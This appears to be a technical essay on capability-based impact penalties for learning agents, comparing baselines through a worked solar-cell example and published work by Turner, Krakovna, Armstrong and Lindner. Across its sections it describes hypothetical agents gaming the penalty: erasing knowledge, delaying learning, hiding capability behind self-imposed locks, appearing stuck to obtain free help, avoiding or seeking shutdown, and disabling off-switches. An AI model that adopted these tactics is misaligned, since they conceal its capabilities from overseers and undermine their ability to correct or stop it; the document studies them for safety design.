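Now a missing feed or forgotten French can't offset gains in materials science, and blocking the feed doesn't reduce the penalty under the inaction baseline, even after the agent has read the book. However, this formula requires more testing and is more sensitive to noise. Test scores vary by chance and the formula counts only increases, so an agent that has learned nothing would still be penalized slightly in each subject. Allowing a margin for error above each baseline would help.

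With separate scores, and with the feed and the textbook in different subjects, the two baselines give these totals:

| What the agent does | Units paid, starting state | Units paid, inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 0 |
| Blocks the feed and does nothing else | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the textbook and keeps it | 190 | 135 |
| Reads the textbook and blocks the feed | 135 | 135 |
| Reads the textbook and erases it after step 5 | 115 | 60 |
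| Reads the textbook and takes the course | 430 | 375 |

An agent that blocks its own feed may also block corrections to faulty data, safety notices and instructions from the owner. The starting-state baseline gives it a reason to avoid anything that would make it more capable. The loss of passive learning may itself harm nobody, unlike interference in the sushi restaurant, which deprives someone of dinner. A safety team that wants a hard ceiling on capability might even welcome that loss. But if designers don't want the feed to add to the agent's capability, they can close it themselves.

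### Learning late and forgetting early

A level charge multiplies the size of a gain by how long the agent has it, so the agent can reduce the charge by learning later or forgetting sooner. After step 5, the agent has collected its reward of 100, but keeping the textbook knowledge would add 15 units to the penalty at each of the five remaining steps. Erasing it avoids those 75 units under both baselines. With a penalty weight of 0.5, an agent under the inaction baseline ends up with 100 − 67.5 = 32.5 if it keeps the knowledge and 100 − 30 = 70 if it erases it.

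Delay is especially attractive when the feed will deliver the same material anyway. Suppose the contents of the textbook will arrive on the feed at step 6. The inaction baseline then includes them from step 6 onwards, so if the agent reads the book at step 2, it incurs a penalty of 15 units for each of steps 2 to 5, a total of 60. If it waits for the feed, it incurs no penalty. If the reward of 100 is available only at step 5, the agent will still read the book unless the weight is above 100/60, or about 1.67. But if a solar cell earns the same reward at step 9 as at step 5, any positive weight makes the agent wait. A lateness penalty of 5 per step would reduce the reward by 20 for a four-step delay, and the agent would then wait only if the weight were above a third.

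Waiting reduces the penalty by the same 60 when the baseline is the starting state. But this baseline also penalizes the agent for the material once it arrives, so the agent has a reason to block that delivery too, as soon as it no longer needs the knowledge for its task.

Some of this is harmless. An agent that could read the book at step 4 without delaying the reward would save 30 units and give its owner the same solar cell. The owner would lose only the time to recover if the book turned out to be the wrong one.

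If designers count a switched-off agent as having no capability, shutdown is the most thorough way to forget, and the agent incurs no penalty while it is off. Shutting itself down after step 5 would then reduce its penalty by 75 units under the inaction baseline and by 115 under the starting-state baseline. Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down, but a level penalty on increases gives it such a reason.

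The inaction baseline does discourage the agent from escaping shutdown, though. Suppose the owner is going to switch the agent off at step 6 unless it hides. After that step the baseline is zero, so an agent that has read the textbook and hides is penalized for everything it knows, 215 units in total. Against the starting state, the penalty would be 115. Turner and colleagues give this as a reason to penalize increases in ability at all, because an agent that avoids correction has gained a great deal compared with being off.

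### When forgetting is wanted

In the 2020 paper, however, Krakovna and colleagues argue that offsetting is sometimes exactly what a designer needs. In their example, an agent has to go to the shop and opens the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door is offsetting, and a designer would want the agent to do it. The inaction baseline gives it a reason to, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never acted.

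They say that whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the objective. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it afterward. In the conveyor-belt example, the objective is to keep the vase intact, so putting it back on the belt defeats the task.

Lindner and colleagues explain why the bad kind occurs. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt. But people want a task done because of its consequences, which are too numerous to reward one by one, so most go unrewarded. If a penalty applies to all changes, the agent is then penalized for these consequences and gets no reward for them. For tasks with a clear goal state, Lindner and colleagues propose drawing a causal graph of how the agent and its environment affect each other. Anything the goal state causes is a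 consequence of the task, and the agent should leave it alone, but it may undo other changes.

The first example is an access right. At step 4, the solar cell agent obtains a login to a laboratory so that it can run one test, and the login adds 10 units to its capability. Under either baseline, the total penalty is 70 units if the agent keeps the login until step 10, and 20 if it returns the login after collecting its reward at step 5. The owner doesn't want the agent to keep the login, which was a means to making the solar cell and not a consequence of it, so the penalty correctly favors returning it under both baselines.

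The textbook is a harder case because knowledge, unusually, is both a means to the present task and something people may want afterwards. On the causal graph, reading comes before the solar cell, just as opening the door comes before the shop. The finished cell doesn't cause the agent to know materials science. The causal test therefore treats the knowledge like the door and the login, as something the agent may undo, even when the owner wanted an agent that could go on to design a second cell.

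Krakovna and colleagues ask whether the effect "belongs to the objective". This test works better, but only if the designers say what the objective is. Knowing materials science at step 10 is part of "invent a solar cell and be ready to improve it", but not of "invent a solar cell". The answer can also vary between things the agent learned for the same task. The owner might want it to keep the chemistry but forget a partner firm's confidential measurements, and no causal graph would separate the two.

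Naiff and Goel warn that undoing old changes can cause severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. If the owner has let a consultant go because the agent now understands materials, erasing that knowledge at step 6 does more damage than never having learned it. They think short-term offsetting may be desirable, or at least not too bad, but long-term offsetting is much riskier.

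### Paying for the task to stay done

Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline, allowing all offsetting, and relying on the task reward to protect the effects that matter. The agent would receive a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. It would then lose future reward by putting the vase back. They concede that a reward function can't list everything an agent should avoid, but they think it reasonable to expect one to capture what the agent is supposed to achieve.

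For learning, this repair fails in its obvious form. Splitting the reward of 100 at step 5 into six rewards of about 16.7, one for each of steps 5 to 10 on which a working design exists, doesn't stop the agent from erasing the textbook after step 5. The design still exists, so the agent collects every reward. Putting the vase back on the belt undoes the rescue, but a solar cell keeps working even if its inventor forgets how to design it.

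Designers therefore have to reward the skill itself, for example with a fixed reward at every step on which the agent can still pass a test in materials science. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty for the knowledge is 7.5 per step, so the reward has to be larger than that.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewards of this kind, and all three apply here. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Suppose the general course would make the agent more likely to pass the test. At a weight of 0.5, the course incurs a penalty of 15 per step. If the reward for each pass is 8, no improvement in the agent's chances outweighs the penalty, but if the reward is 50, any improvement of more than 30 percentage points does.

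They also object that some tasks have no moment of completion and give reward a little at a time. This is less of a problem for learning than it sounds, because an agent that expects more questions about materials already has a reason to remember the answers. It would still forget between orders if the orders were so far apart that it did better by rereading the book than by remembering it.

Their third objection is that an agent that keeps earning reward after its task is complete has a reason to avoid being switched off. The more the reward exceeds the penalty, the stronger that reason is. With a reward of 8 and a penalty of 7.5, an agent that is switched off after step 5 loses 2.5 in all. With a reward of 50, it loses 212.5. A reward just above the penalty leaves the agent nearly indifferent to shutdown, which is close to what Turner and colleagues wanted.

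But if designers can name a skill, test it and work out the penalty the agent receives for it, they could simply leave that skill out of the capability score. The repair works only for skills the designers knew in advance they would want.

### Restarting the baseline at each reward

Krakovna has suggested a second fix for cases where designers can't change the reward in this way. Whenever the agent earns a task reward, the designers restart the inaction baseline from the agent's current state. From then on, they compare the agent with one that started in that state and did nothing.

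In the solar cell example, the restart comes at step 5, when the agent has 40 units and has already paid 60 for the textbook. Afterwards the baseline includes the book, so the agent isn't penalized for keeping the knowledge and can't lower its penalty by erasing it. This repair also doesn't require anyone to say in advance which skills are worth keeping, so it suits learning better than the other one.

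The restart also removes further penalties for everything else the agent has at that moment. An agent that holds the laboratory login at step 5 has been penalized 20 units for it and can now keep it without further penalty. The total penalty for the general course by step 10 would have been 240 units, but with the restart it is 90. If the agent could take the course at step 5, just before the restart, the penalty would be only 30. Over a series of tasks, the baseline keeps rising. After ten tasks that each require a different 15-unit textbook, the agent is 150 units above where it started and incurs no penalty for staying there.

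Krakovna assumes that rewards are rare and that the designers add no small rewards to guide the agent towards its goal. If the owner rewarded weekly progress reports, the baseline would restart every week, and the agent would have a reason to ask for more frequent reports. She also notes that designers still need inaction rollouts (forecasts of what follows if the agent takes only no-ops) at each restart to catch delayed effects. Without one, the solar cell agent could enrol at step 4 in a course whose lessons begin at step 6, and the lessons would already be part of the baseline when they began.

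Designers can avoid some of this by measuring skills and resources separately. They can restart the baseline for skills at each reward and leave the baseline for access rights where it was at deployment. The agent then has no reason to erase the textbook after step 5, and it still saves 50 units by returning the login. This doesn't address surplus learning or the rising baseline, and a safety team that needs a ceiling would have to set one separately.

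Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the baseline resets at fixed intervals. The agent chooses a plan for the next few steps, and designers compare it with doing nothing over the same period from the agent's current state. The agent has a reason to clean up after itself within each period, but no reason to reverse anything from earlier periods. With periods of five steps, the penalty for the textbook is again 60. However, the agent gains by learning late in a period, since the penalty for reading a book is 15 at step 5 and 75 at step 6. The length of the period also has to fit the task. If the agent needed the login from step 4 to step 7, the second period's baseline would already include the login, and the agent would have no reason to give it back.

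### Paying to lose options

An agent can also lower the penalty without forgetting or waiting. Stuart Armstrong has shown that these penalties can make an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its preferences differ from those of its future self.

In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which is to reach a red button, worth $p$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, being $n$ squares from the red button gives the robot an attainable utility of $p\gamma^n$ for that goal. The robot starts seven squares away, and the direct route to the blue button passes within three squares of the red one. Under both the starting-state and the inaction baseline, the comparison is with a robot that stayed put, so at distance $n$ the penalty is

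$$p\,|\gamma^7 - \gamma^n|$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 1$, this comes to about 0.25 at the closest point. The robot can avoid this penalty by taking a very long detour. Suppose it can also restrict its own movements for a while, so that it could not reach the red button in fewer than seven turns. Then it can take the direct route and incur no penalty at those points. It never intended to go to the red button, so it loses nothing through the restriction and would even give up some reward to have it. Armstrong calls this a money pump, because others could extract reward from the agent in exchange for taking away options it was never going to use.

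The solar cell agent could do something similar. It reads the textbook and installs a lock that stops it from using materials science for anything except this solar cell until the end of step 10. If the designers' tests cover other uses of the subject, its score stays at the level the feed alone would have produced. The agent saves up to 135 units, so at a weight of 0.5 it would give up as much as 67.5 in reward to have the lock. At step 11 the lock opens, and the agent has all 45 units. Turner had earlier worried about the same trick, in the form of a device that holds an agent back whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal.

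Turner replied to Armstrong that this is sometimes a good thing, since the agent might gain power in a narrow, specialised way instead of in general. A designer who wants a solar cell and little else might well be pleased with an agent that can use its knowledge for nothing else. The lower penalty is fair if the owner controls this restriction, because the agent really is less capable while it is in place. If the agent can lift the restriction whenever it likes, it has only hidden its capability.

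If the state records whether the lock is on, the agent's preferences are formally consistent. But the penalty depends on the lock, so the agent still has an incentive to seek a lock.

### Comparing with the current state

Many of these problems come from penalizing the same gain repeatedly, so designers might compare the agent with itself one step earlier, setting $B_t = C_{t-1}$. When someone suggested a similar idea to Turner in 2020, he said he liked it and kept returning to it, but that it seemed to give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down.

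He reasoned that a running agent that could avoid shutdown has high attainable utility for most goals, so letting someone switch it off is a very large change from the current state. In the solar cell example, the agent has 40 units after step 5. If the designers penalize losses as well as gains, as Turner and colleagues do, the penalty is 40 units for accepting shutdown at step 6 and 1 unit, for the feed, if the agent hides from it.

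Penalizing only increases avoids this, because a drop from 40 to zero carries no penalty. The current state then looks like a fairly good baseline for learning. The agent receives a penalty of 15 for the textbook once, at step 2, and gets nothing back for erasing it. Reading early brings no larger a penalty than reading late. If the agent erases the book and needs it again, it receives another penalty of 15. The objection returns only if the designers also penalize losses to stop the agent from destroying skills.

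The data feed is still a problem. The penalty counts every unit the feed delivers, so the total for the run is 25 units, and the agent can reduce it by 10 by cutting off the feed. To remove that incentive as well, designers have to compare what the agent knows after each step with what it would have known if it had done nothing on that step alone.

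## Comparing each step with doing nothing

The stepwise baseline compares the agent with a version of itself that behaved the same way until the last step and then did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues write $s_t^{(t-1)}$ for the state that would have followed, so the baseline is

$$B_t = C\big(s_t^{(t-1)}\big)$$

When the solar cell agent reads the textbook at step 2, it has 37 units. It would have had 22 if it had done nothing on that step, so the penalty is 15. At step 3, the idle version has read the textbook too, so both have 38 units and there is no further penalty. Over the run, the penalty totals 15 units for the textbook, or 45 if the agent also takes the general course, compared with 135 and 375 under the inaction baseline.

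The idle version also receives the data feed, so the agent isn't penalized for it and gains nothing by cutting it off. The agent also gains nothing by erasing the textbook. Erasing it at step 6 would leave the agent with 26 units and the idle version with 41, but the penalty counts only increases, so it is zero whether or not the agent erases the textbook. The length of the run makes no difference. Any penalty weight between about 0.67 and 6.7 leads the agent to read the textbook and skip the course.

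### Why Turner and colleagues chose it

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. They favored it because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes doing nothing. They also wanted to allow for people's responses to the agent. A designer who uses this baseline assumes that the processes around the agent will keep adjusting well to whatever it does.

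Turner and colleagues tested the choice of baseline in five gridworlds, where the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. A planning agent with the stepwise baseline got the best outcome in all five. When they changed only the baseline, the agent put the vase back under the inaction baseline, and it stopped the pallet and disabled its off-switch under the starting-state baseline. The agents had perfect models of these small worlds and learned no skills in them, so the results support the stepwise baseline for side effects and only suggest that it would work for learning.

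Designers can compute the stepwise baseline from the previous state alone, whereas the inaction baseline depends on how long the run has lasted. They can still estimate it by testing an idle copy of the agent, but they need a fresh copy before each step. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, argues that an agent wants to restrict its future self because the penalty's measure takes the best result over everything the agent could do, not because the baseline resets at every step. If capability means present performance, the stepwise penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on two successive states.

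Comparing each step with doing nothing still penalizes upkeep. If an agent's knowledge goes out of date by 1 unit per step, keeping it at 20 incurs a penalty of 1 at every step, or 10 over the run. That is much less than the 55 under the inaction baseline, but the penalty continues for as long as the agent works, even though it has learned nothing new.

### Refunds for forgetting

An agent gains nothing by erasing the textbook only because the penalty ignores decreases in capability. Designers might prefer to refund the penalty for those decreases, because an agent shouldn't keep being penalized for a skill it has given up. Work on side-effect penalties doesn't seem to have examined how a refund affects learning, but the effect can be worked out with a little algebra.

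Assume that doing nothing leaves capability unchanged, that the run has no end, and that capability stays within some limit. The charge at each step is then the change in capability, and the discounted total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(C_{t+1}-C_t) \;=\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C_{t+1} \;-\; C_0$$

The agent can't change $C_0$, so the part of the penalty it can affect is $1-\gamma$ per step for each unit of capability it holds, and it again gains by forgetting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 15 units from the textbook add a penalty of 1.5 per step. An agent that reads the book at step 2 and erases it at step 6 receives a total penalty of 5.2, discounted to step 2, instead of 15. With a factor of 0.996, the total is 0.24.

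This result has a close relative in research on reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state. Adding such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of addition may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

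If $\Phi$ is minus the capability score, the penalty at each step is $\gamma C_{t+1} - C_t$, and the discounted total is $-C_0$ whatever the agent does, so a penalty of this form would deter nothing. The refunded charge differs from it by $(1-\gamma)C_{t+1}$, which is the rent, so all of its deterrent effect comes from the rent. A capability penalty is meant to change the best policy, which people who shape rewards try to avoid.

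*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that an extra term remains in a run that ends, and here that term is the agent's final capability. Without discounting, the refunded charge over ten steps totals $C_{10}-C_0$, less whatever the feed contributed. If the agent reads the textbook, takes the course, earns 120 and erases everything at step 10, its total penalty for that learning is zero.

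An agent can even collect refunds repeatedly. Suppose a nightly backup restores deleted files. The agent deletes its notes on materials science and receives a refund of 15. It then does nothing while the backup restores them, and it incurs no penalty because the idle version gets them back too. It can repeat this every two steps. The cancellation in the formula depended on capability staying the same when the agent does nothing, but here the backup increases it.

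Changing the tests during a run causes a similar problem. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed over time. If the solar cell agent learned some chemistry before the tests covered it, the agent could delete that knowledge once they did and be rewarded for reversing a penalty it had never received.

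### Charging for increases, or for any change

Penalizing only increases in capability removes the agent's reward for losing a capability, the recurring penalty for holding one, and the reward it can get from backups. But the agent is then penalized again for relearning, so it has a reason to keep anything it might need later. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that a one-time bonus doesn't accumulate as a repeated one does, though it can still change which course of action an agent prefers.

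This tendency to hoard is mostly welcome for skills, since the owner usually wants an agent that remembers, but it is a problem for access rights. The agent receives a penalty of 10 units when it obtains the laboratory login, and it recovers none of that by returning the login. It therefore does better to keep the login if there is any chance of needing it again.

Turner and colleagues penalize absolute change, so a fall in ability counts as much as an equal rise. Erasing the textbook therefore adds another 15 to the penalty. The rule protects skills the owner wants to keep, but it also penalizes the agent for deleting a partner firm's confidential data or returning the login. The table gives the undiscounted totals for a run of ten steps.

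| What the agent does | Increases only | With refunds | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts off the feed for good at step 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Reads the textbook and keeps it | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reads the textbook and later erases it | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Reads the textbook, erases it and reads it again | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Reads the textbook and takes the course | 45 | 45 | 45 |

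A designer who scores skills and resources separately can penalize them differently. Penalizing only increases suits skills. For access rights, the designer can reverse earlier penalties when the agent gives up access, which gives it a reason to do so. A penalty at every step the agent holds access is also appropriate, because access matters for as long as the agent has it.

The stepwise baseline also removes the reason to shut down that a penalty on the level of capability creates. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, so an agent penalized only for increases gains nothing by switching itself off. If the penalty is on absolute change, decreases count too, and switching itself off incurs a large penalty.

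### A book that stays on the shelf

All these figures are calculated with $C$ as a measure of present performance. If designers use attainable utility instead, the penalty for reading the textbook nearly disappears, because an optimal agent that does nothing for one step can read the book on the next.

Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 on every step that the agent begins with the book already read. With a discount factor of 0.996, an agent that has just read the book can expect a return of $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$. An agent that did nothing can read it on the next step and expect $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$. The difference is 1, or 0.4% of the skill's value. In Turner and colleagues' formula, with this as the only auxiliary goal and their default weight of 0.67, the penalty for reading would be about 0.0027, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task in their gridworlds.

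Turner and colleagues don't apply their penalty to learning, but they found the same weakness in an example with an off-switch. The auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is running, and the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps. Disabling it at step 1 gives a value of 250. Doing nothing at step 1 gives 249, because an optimal agent would disable the switch at step 2. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore only 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being off.

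Their remedy is an inaction rollout, in which both versions of the agent wait several steps before the comparison. By then the version that did nothing has been switched off and can't achieve anything, so the agent receives nearly the full penalty for disabling the switch.

Waiting doesn't help as long as the textbook stays available. After nine no-ops, or ninety, the idle version can still read it on the next step, so the difference is still 1. But if the owner takes the book away at step 4 and the rollout continues past that point, the idle version can no longer read it, and the difference jumps to 250. The penalty then depends on whether the book was about to be taken away, when it should depend on how much the agent learned.

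Lindner and colleagues criticize inaction rollouts for another reason. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the forecast assumes it will do nothing afterwards. They suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy. For learning, this would make the penalty too low again, even if it measured present performance. The agent's policy is to read the textbook, so the version that idled for one step would read it on the next, and both versions would soon get the same score. A forecast in which both versions stay idle gives the right answer of 15.

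### Learning that arrives later

Inaction rollouts do fix a different fault, which is that delayed gains can escape the penalty. Suppose that at step 4 the agent schedules a training job that will run at step 6 and add 30 units. At step 4, its capability is the same as if it had done nothing. At step 6, the job runs whether or not the agent acts, so it would gain the 30 units even by doing nothing and is never penalized for them.

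A second feed works similarly. If the agent subscribes at step 4 to a service that adds 1 unit per step from then on, it is penalized 1 at step 4 and nothing afterwards. By step 10, it has gained 7 units but received a total penalty of only 1.

With a rollout, designers compare what the two versions will have learned later if both do nothing from now on. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single future step. In their gridworlds, the rollout's length hardly affected the results as long as it covered the relevant events. But an agent could exploit a fixed length by scheduling a job to start after the rollout ends. If designers look nine steps ahead, they miss a job scheduled to start in ten, and one step later the job is already part of the baseline.

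Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, giving less weight to distant ones. Applied to capability, their rollout value is

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, C\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ no-ops. Designers calculate this for the agent's actual state and for the baseline state, and charge for the difference.

For the textbook, the difference is 15 at every future step, so the penalty is still 15. The training job produces its 30 units two steps after the agent schedules it, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the penalty is $30 \times 0.9^2 = 24.3$. An agent that waited and did the same training itself at step 6 would be penalized 30, which is also 24.3 when discounted to step 4. So scheduling brings no advantage if the rollout and the agent use the same discount factor. The penalty for the subscription is now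 10 at step 4, because the forecast includes all the later deliveries.

This formula also penalizes temporary access less than permanent access. A login that expires automatically after three steps incurs a penalty of about 2.7, compared with 10 for a permanent one, so the agent has an incentive to request the shortest access that is enough for the task.

The rollout also includes what the feed will deliver. If the textbook's contents are due to arrive at step 6, an agent that reads the textbook at step 2 is only four steps ahead of its idle version, so its penalty is 5.2 instead of 15.

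A lock that opens by itself can also delay a gain. The materials science lock that opens after step 10 hides the gain even more effectively under the stepwise baseline without rollouts than under the earlier baselines. The agent shows no gain when it reads the textbook, and when the lock opens at step 11, it also opens in the version where the agent does nothing at that step, so the comparison shows no difference. The inaction baseline would at least start penalizing the gain at step 11. A rollout can detect the gain only if it extends past step 11.

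### Paying for something the agent could still stop

Rollouts create a new problem. In the example of the trip to the shop, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the front door. Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it.

Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) gives a sharper example. An agent driving along a straight road must accelerate to get moving. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the car is moving, doing nothing keeps it moving, so the agent incurs a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, even if it intends to stop. After that, running the red light is the default and adds no penalty, while stopping would probably incur one.

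Learning has cases like this whenever a process continues by itself. The solar cell agent might start a program to find one article, and the program would read an entire library if left alone. In an inaction rollout, the agent never stops the program, so it receives the penalty for the whole library as soon as it starts the program. That penalty may be so large that the agent never looks for the article. If it does start the program, it has no reason to stop it, and under absolute change it would receive another penalty for stopping it.

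One possible fix, which isn't in the literature on side effects, is to refund the penalty only for learning that hasn't happened yet. If the agent cancels the training job at step 5, it gets back 27, worth 24.3 at step 4, which exactly equals the penalty it received. If it erases something it has already learned, it gets nothing back. The refund must be limited to penalties the agent has received, or it could gain reward by cancelling a course that its owner had booked for it. Designers would therefore need to keep a record of past penalties, and they could no longer compute the penalty from two successive states alone.

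### When doing nothing is free

Because no-ops incur no penalty, the agent has a reason to wait for knowledge to arrive. Suppose the feed will deliver the textbook at step 6 and the solar cell yields the same reward at step 9 as at step 5. Without rollouts, waiting avoids 15 units of penalty, so the agent waits at any positive penalty weight. If each step of delay reduces the reward by 5, or 20 in all, the agent waits only when the weight is above 1.33. Under the inaction baseline, waiting avoided 60 units and the threshold was a third. The stepwise baseline therefore weakens the incentive to stall, and a rollout discounted at 0.9 weakens it further, raising the threshold to about 3.9.

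People's responses open another route. Suppose a colleague notices that the agent is making no progress and installs a new tool for it, or sits down to explain the chemistry. This help arrives on a step when the agent did nothing, so it is free. An agent that learns this has a reason to look stuck. Turner and colleagues wanted a baseline that allows for what people do in response, and here that allowance becomes a loophole. (An agent can also build a second agent and then idle while the other one works.)

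Doing nothing may also change an agent's capability. If the agent's software sorts and summarizes its notes whenever the agent is idle, the no-op raises the agent's capability, and therefore the baseline.

Small gains are harder to handle under this baseline than under the others. To allow a margin for test errors, a designer might ignore differences of less than 1 unit. The agent can then read the textbook a few pages at a time, gain half a unit per step, and have all 15 units after 30 steps without a penalty. With the inaction baseline, the same small gains would soon add up to more than the margin. A designer who needs a margin should apply it to the sum of the agent's gains over the run, not to each step.

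Without a margin, noise in the test scores can trigger the penalty. If each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, a penalty that counts only increases will average about 0.56 units per step even when the agent learns nothing. If designers guarantee that a no-op receives no penalty, the noise adds a small average penalty to every other action.

Lindner and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, which they call an inaction incentive. In an environment that is very sensitive to ordinary actions, everything the agent does differs a lot from doing nothing, so a penalty weighted heavily enough to prevent serious side effects also stops the agent from acting. They expect the problem to grow as agents become better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

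Learning by doing has the same structure. An agent that runs experiments can't avoid learning something from each one. Suppose the solar cell needed the textbook and 150 experiments, each teaching the agent 1 unit. The required learning would total 165 units, and the reward of 100 would exceed the penalty only if the weight were below 0.61. But the weight has to be above 0.67 to keep the agent from taking the general course, so no weight would get the work done without the course.

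Lindner and colleagues note that the danger of doing nothing is a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, because the agent may be in the middle of something. If an agent has just switched on a furnace, leaving it unattended shouldn't be the option with the lowest penalty.

A penalty measured against doing nothing can suppress a useful action. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, gave a deep-learning agent a gridworld in which it could smash vats on its way to a goal. They chose the stepwise baseline for the same two reasons as Turner and colleagues, and compared single steps using randomly generated auxiliary goals. In a version with no people, adding the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from about 4% to over 99%. In another version, a person was trapped in the vat that blocked the shortest route. Without the penalty, the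 agent smashed that vat as a shortcut and freed the person in 99% of episodes. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Adding a reward for improving the person's situation raised the rate to 99.8%.

Tong and colleagues penalize only losses of ability, because they are concerned with damage. A capability penalty applies to gains instead, so we can't tell from their results how it would affect learning. But the rescue resembles required learning in that it needed an action the penalty discouraged. It happened reliably only when something in the reward encouraged it.

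### Turner's revised penalty

In 2020, Turner proposed a penalty for much more capable agents that keeps the one-step comparison and changes almost everything else:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s'_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s'_\varnothing)],\;0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the agent's own task, $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, $s'_a$ is the state after the agent's action, and $s'_\varnothing$ is the state after a no-op. The case with two possible materials, in which reading the textbook raises attainable utility from 72.9 to 81, shows what each part does.

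Besides measuring ability on the agent's own goal, Turner left out the reward that the agent earns immediately. Otherwise, when the cell is ready and the agent can collect 100, it would pay for the 10 units that it gains by collecting now instead of a step later. (Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, observed that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to pursue immediate reward.)

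Turner also stopped penalizing decreases in attainable utility. Once the agent collects the 100, it can't do so again, so its attainable utility falls from 100 to zero, and a penalty on absolute change would penalize it for finishing its task. Cautious plans often lower an agent's attainable utility too, and he didn't want to discourage them.

The denominator is the disadvantage of inaction, or how much the agent loses by idling for one step. Turner's earlier formula divided by the value of doing nothing, which grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the penalty shrank when it mattered most. That formula also gave an agent almost no penalty for preventing a shutdown that was five minutes away. Dividing by the loss from a single idle step keeps small differences from vanishing.

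This does correct the penalty for reading the textbook, which was too small. Reading raises attainable utility by 8.1 compared with a no-op, and idling for one step lowers it by 7.29, so the penalty is about $1.1\lambda$. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is almost exactly $\lambda$, even though reading raises attainable utility by only 0.4.

But each of the two steps needed to build the cell receives the same penalty, since each brings the reward one step closer. The revised penalty therefore applies equally to every productive step, whether that step is reading a whole textbook or tightening a screw. A general course that doesn't help with this cell leaves attainable utility at 72.9, as a no-op would, so it takes time but incurs no penalty.

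Turner tested the formula in the off-switch gridworld. With the original penalty and no rollouts, the agent disabled its off-switch for any weight up to 1, but with the revised penalty it did so only for weights up to 0.125. He left open whether the formula would produce mild behaviour in richer environments, and suggested experiments to find out.

By this stage, he thought the choice of no-op mattered little, and that even a randomly selected action would work unless the baseline action systematically helped the agent gain attainable utility. In another discussion that year, he suggested training a simpler policy to stand in for inaction at each step, so that the baseline would reflect what should normally happen, which for the solar cell agent includes reading the textbook.

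## Comparing with what would have been learned anyway

The inaction and stepwise baselines both charge for required learning, because an agent that does nothing doesn't read the textbook. The reference-learner baseline compares the agent with another agent, or a plan, that studies and does the same task. If $s_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the state that this reference would have reached after $t$ steps from the same start, the baseline and the agent's excess over it are

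$$B_t = C\big(s_t^{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad E_t = \max(C_t - B_t,\ 0)$$

A level charge penalizes the agent for the excess $E_t$ at every step. A one-off charge penalizes it only when the excess grows, so the penalty at step $t$ is $\max(E_t - E_{t-1},\ 0)$.

Suppose the reference reads the textbook at step 2 and skips the general course. If the solar cell agent does the same, its excess is zero throughout. If it also takes the course at step 3, it is 30 units above the reference for eight steps. The penalty is then 240 units with the level charge or 30 with the one-off charge. The course adds only 20 to the reward, so the agent skips it at any weight above 0.083 with the level charge, or above 0.67 with the one-off charge.

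The agent isn't penalized for the learning the task requires, so no weight is too high for that learning. This also helps with the solar cell that needed 150 experiments, for which no weight worked under the stepwise baseline. A reference that runs the same experiments learns the same 150 units from them, so with any weight above 0.67 the agent does the work and skips the course.

The reference receives the data feed and keeps its knowledge up to date, so the agent is not penalized for doing either. The agent also gains nothing by erasing the textbook after step 5, because that would only put it below the baseline.

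Krakovna and colleagues came close to this design in their 2020 paper, though their subject was side effects. They imagine possible future tasks and run two agents on each. The real agent starts from its present state, and a reference agent starts from the state to which a baseline policy would have led. Whichever reaches the goal first waits for the other, and the real agent earns a reward only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world, if the agent needs $n$ steps and the reference needs $n'$, the reward is

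$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$$

The agent therefore gets no credit for being ahead of the reference. Krakovna and colleagues go no further, but subtracting this amount from what the agent could achieve alone gives $\max(\gamma^n - \gamma^{n'}, 0)$, a capability penalty for that goal.

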